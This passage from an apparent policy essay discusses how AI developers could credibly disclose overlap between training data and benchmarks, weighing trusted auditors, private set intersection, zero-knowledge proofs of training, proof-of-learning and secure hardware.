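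Finally, even accurate disclosures may be uninformative. After US law required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company was less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. AI developers could respond in the same way, by truthfully announcing that their training data "may contain any public benchmark" without telling evaluators which ones it does contain.

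The argument about impact applies less to overlap than to the consumer protections Shen and colleagues mostly discuss. Few people buying a chatbot will read a table of overlap figures, but the evaluators who rank the models will, and their rankings influence buyers. Shen and colleagues recommend writing rules for such intermediaries. A rule could also easily close the gap between what the law requires and what evaluators need by copying the Transparency Index's indicator almost word for word. Enforcement is harder, because somebody has to be able to check the figures.

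### Proving low overlap without publishing the data

Developers could let a trusted outside auditor search their training data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. Shen and colleagues describe something similar in a lawsuit against OpenAI, where a US district court allowed data owners to inspect training data for their own work. But Islam and Zaman found that none of the 41 releases they examined named an independent third party with direct access to the developer's data.

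An auditor can search only what the developer provides. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports on a copyright case in which Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training data. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this seemed "rather fanciful". The judge's doubt doesn't prove that Meta left anything out, but a developer with incomplete records could mislead an auditor unintentionally.

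Auditors can catch large omissions by comparing the number of tokens in the files with the number recorded in the training logs. If the logs record 10 trillion tokens and the files hold 9 trillion, some data is missing. A leaked test of 100,000 tokens is far too small to detect this way. The test could also have leaked through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, synthetic text or an earlier model, so auditors need the data for all of these.

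The auditor might also ask the model to recite text and check whether the files contain it. Missing text would be a reason for suspicion but not proof. Shen and colleagues cite work showing that language models can piece together fragments to produce, word for word, a passage that was never in the training data.

A cryptographic technique called private set intersection could replace the trusted auditor with a calculation. Each side cuts its text into short overlapping sequences, for instance of eight tokens, and scrambles each sequence with its own secret key. The test's owner sends its scrambled sequences to the developer, which scrambles them again and returns them. The developer also sends its own scrambled sequences to the owner, which scrambles them again.

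The keys give the same result in either order, so two sequences match after both scramblings only if the originals were identical. The owner can count the matches and trace them to its own questions without learning anything else about the training data. The developer never sees the questions, whereas a search service would expose a secret test.

Private set intersection is well established, but nobody appears to have published a demonstration on a commercial model's training data. Scale would be a challenge, because ten trillion tokens contain about as many overlapping sequences. The developer would have to send 32 bytes for each sequence, or 320 terabytes in total, unless it compressed them. Like Meta's 8-gram search for Llama 3, the method would also miss a benchmark question that had been fully reworded.

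The developer could still leave files out, and the calculation would not detect the omission. The test's owner could cheat too. For example, someone preparing a copyright lawsuit could submit the text of a novel as a "test" and learn whether the company trained on it. Developers would therefore want an independent body to approve each test first.

Cryptographic proofs of training address the problem of omitted files. Before training, the developer would publish a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the dataset. It would then prove that every training step had used only data consistent with that fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof would let it do this without revealing the data. Shen and colleagues present this as a direction for research. Abbaszadeh and colleagues, whom they cite, demonstrated such a proof in 2024 on an image network with about 10 million parameters. It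 took roughly 15 minutes of computation per training step. A small language model with 7 billion parameters is about 700 times as large.

Another approach, proof-of-learning, takes less computation. The developer saves copies of the model during training so that a verifier can repeat selected steps. *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think* (2023), which Shen and colleagues cite, describes ways to fake these records. Developers could also use secure hardware, in which a sealed part of a processor certifies which program it is running. It could certify that a particular program had trained the model on a sealed dataset, or search the data for test questions without showing either side the other's files.

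All these proofs depend on exact matching, because changing a single character changes the fingerprint. They could show which files a developer used, but not whether those files contained a paraphrase of the test, so an auditor would still have to search for paraphrases. If the developer built its model from another company's model, or trained it on that model's output, the proof would also have to cover that company's training data.

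Until such proofs are practical for large models, developers could at least publish the fingerprint. This would take very little effort and would stop a developer from secretly deleting test questions from its files before an audit. A developer could still train on those questions and leave them out of the fingerprinted files.
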